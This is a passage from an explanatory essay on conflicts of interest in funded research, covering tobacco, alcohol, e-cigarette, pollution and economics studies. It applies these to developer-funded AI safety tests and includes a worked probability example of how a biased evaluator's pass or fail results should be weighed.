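| Apparently sound work | Industry-funded studies of e-cigarettes for quitting smoking | The Health Effects Institute's check of the air pollution studies |

The regulator in Gujarat already thought the audits were useless, and repeat measurements confirmed this. The pollution reanalysis, by contrast, earned trust because car makers and their regulator had both paid for it and its results held up.

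The ventilation study's fabricated data could easily have misled readers because nothing in the centre's name indicated tobacco funding. Other industries have concealed their involvement in the same way. A researcher quoted in *Alcohol industry involvement in science* describes alcohol industry representatives presenting themselves as a non-profit scientific body or a neutral broker between public and private interests.

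Readers may also underestimate bias in publicly funded research. Participants in Barrios's survey discounted a merger study less when its author had worked for the government than when the author had worked for a private company. Yet the researchers cite work showing that government-funded studies tend to find larger economic benefits from public spending, and that central banks' own papers find larger benefits from one of their main policies. Central bank economists may simply know more about their bank's policies, but public employers may also have a stake in the findings.

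A biased safety test can harm people who never read it if others believe it. A regulator might allow the release of a dangerous model, and other companies might copy the model's inadequate safeguards. If people later discover the bias, honest evaluators also lose credibility, because readers will suspect hidden conflicts of interest in their work too.

Discounting sound research because a company funded it causes harm that is harder to notice. Someone who ignores every industry-funded study of e-cigarettes and quitting smoking loses useful data, since Cochrane's conclusions were the same with those studies included. With AI, a regulator might pay for an unnecessary second test, delay a useful product, or dismiss an accurate warning because the developer had paid for the research.

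Readers should not discount good and bad news equally when an evaluator favours the developer. They should trust it less than an unbiased evaluator when it passes a model, and more when it fails one. Suppose 80 of 100 models are safe. An unbiased evaluator passes 95% of the safe models and 20% of the dangerous ones, while a biased evaluator passes 99% of the safe models and 60% of the dangerous ones. A model that passes then has a 95% chance of being safe if the evaluator is unbiased, but only an 87% chance if the evaluator is biased. A model that fails has an 80% chance of being dangerous if the evaluator is unbiased, and a 91% chance if the evaluator is biased.

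A possible conflict of interest can reduce trust even in findings that go against the industry. Barrios's participants read about a study of a ride-sharing company's effects on a city. When they learned that the data were private, their trust fell by 27% if the result suited the industry and by 13% if it didn't. An AI company that pays for an honest test and publishes an embarrassing result may therefore get less credit than it deserves.
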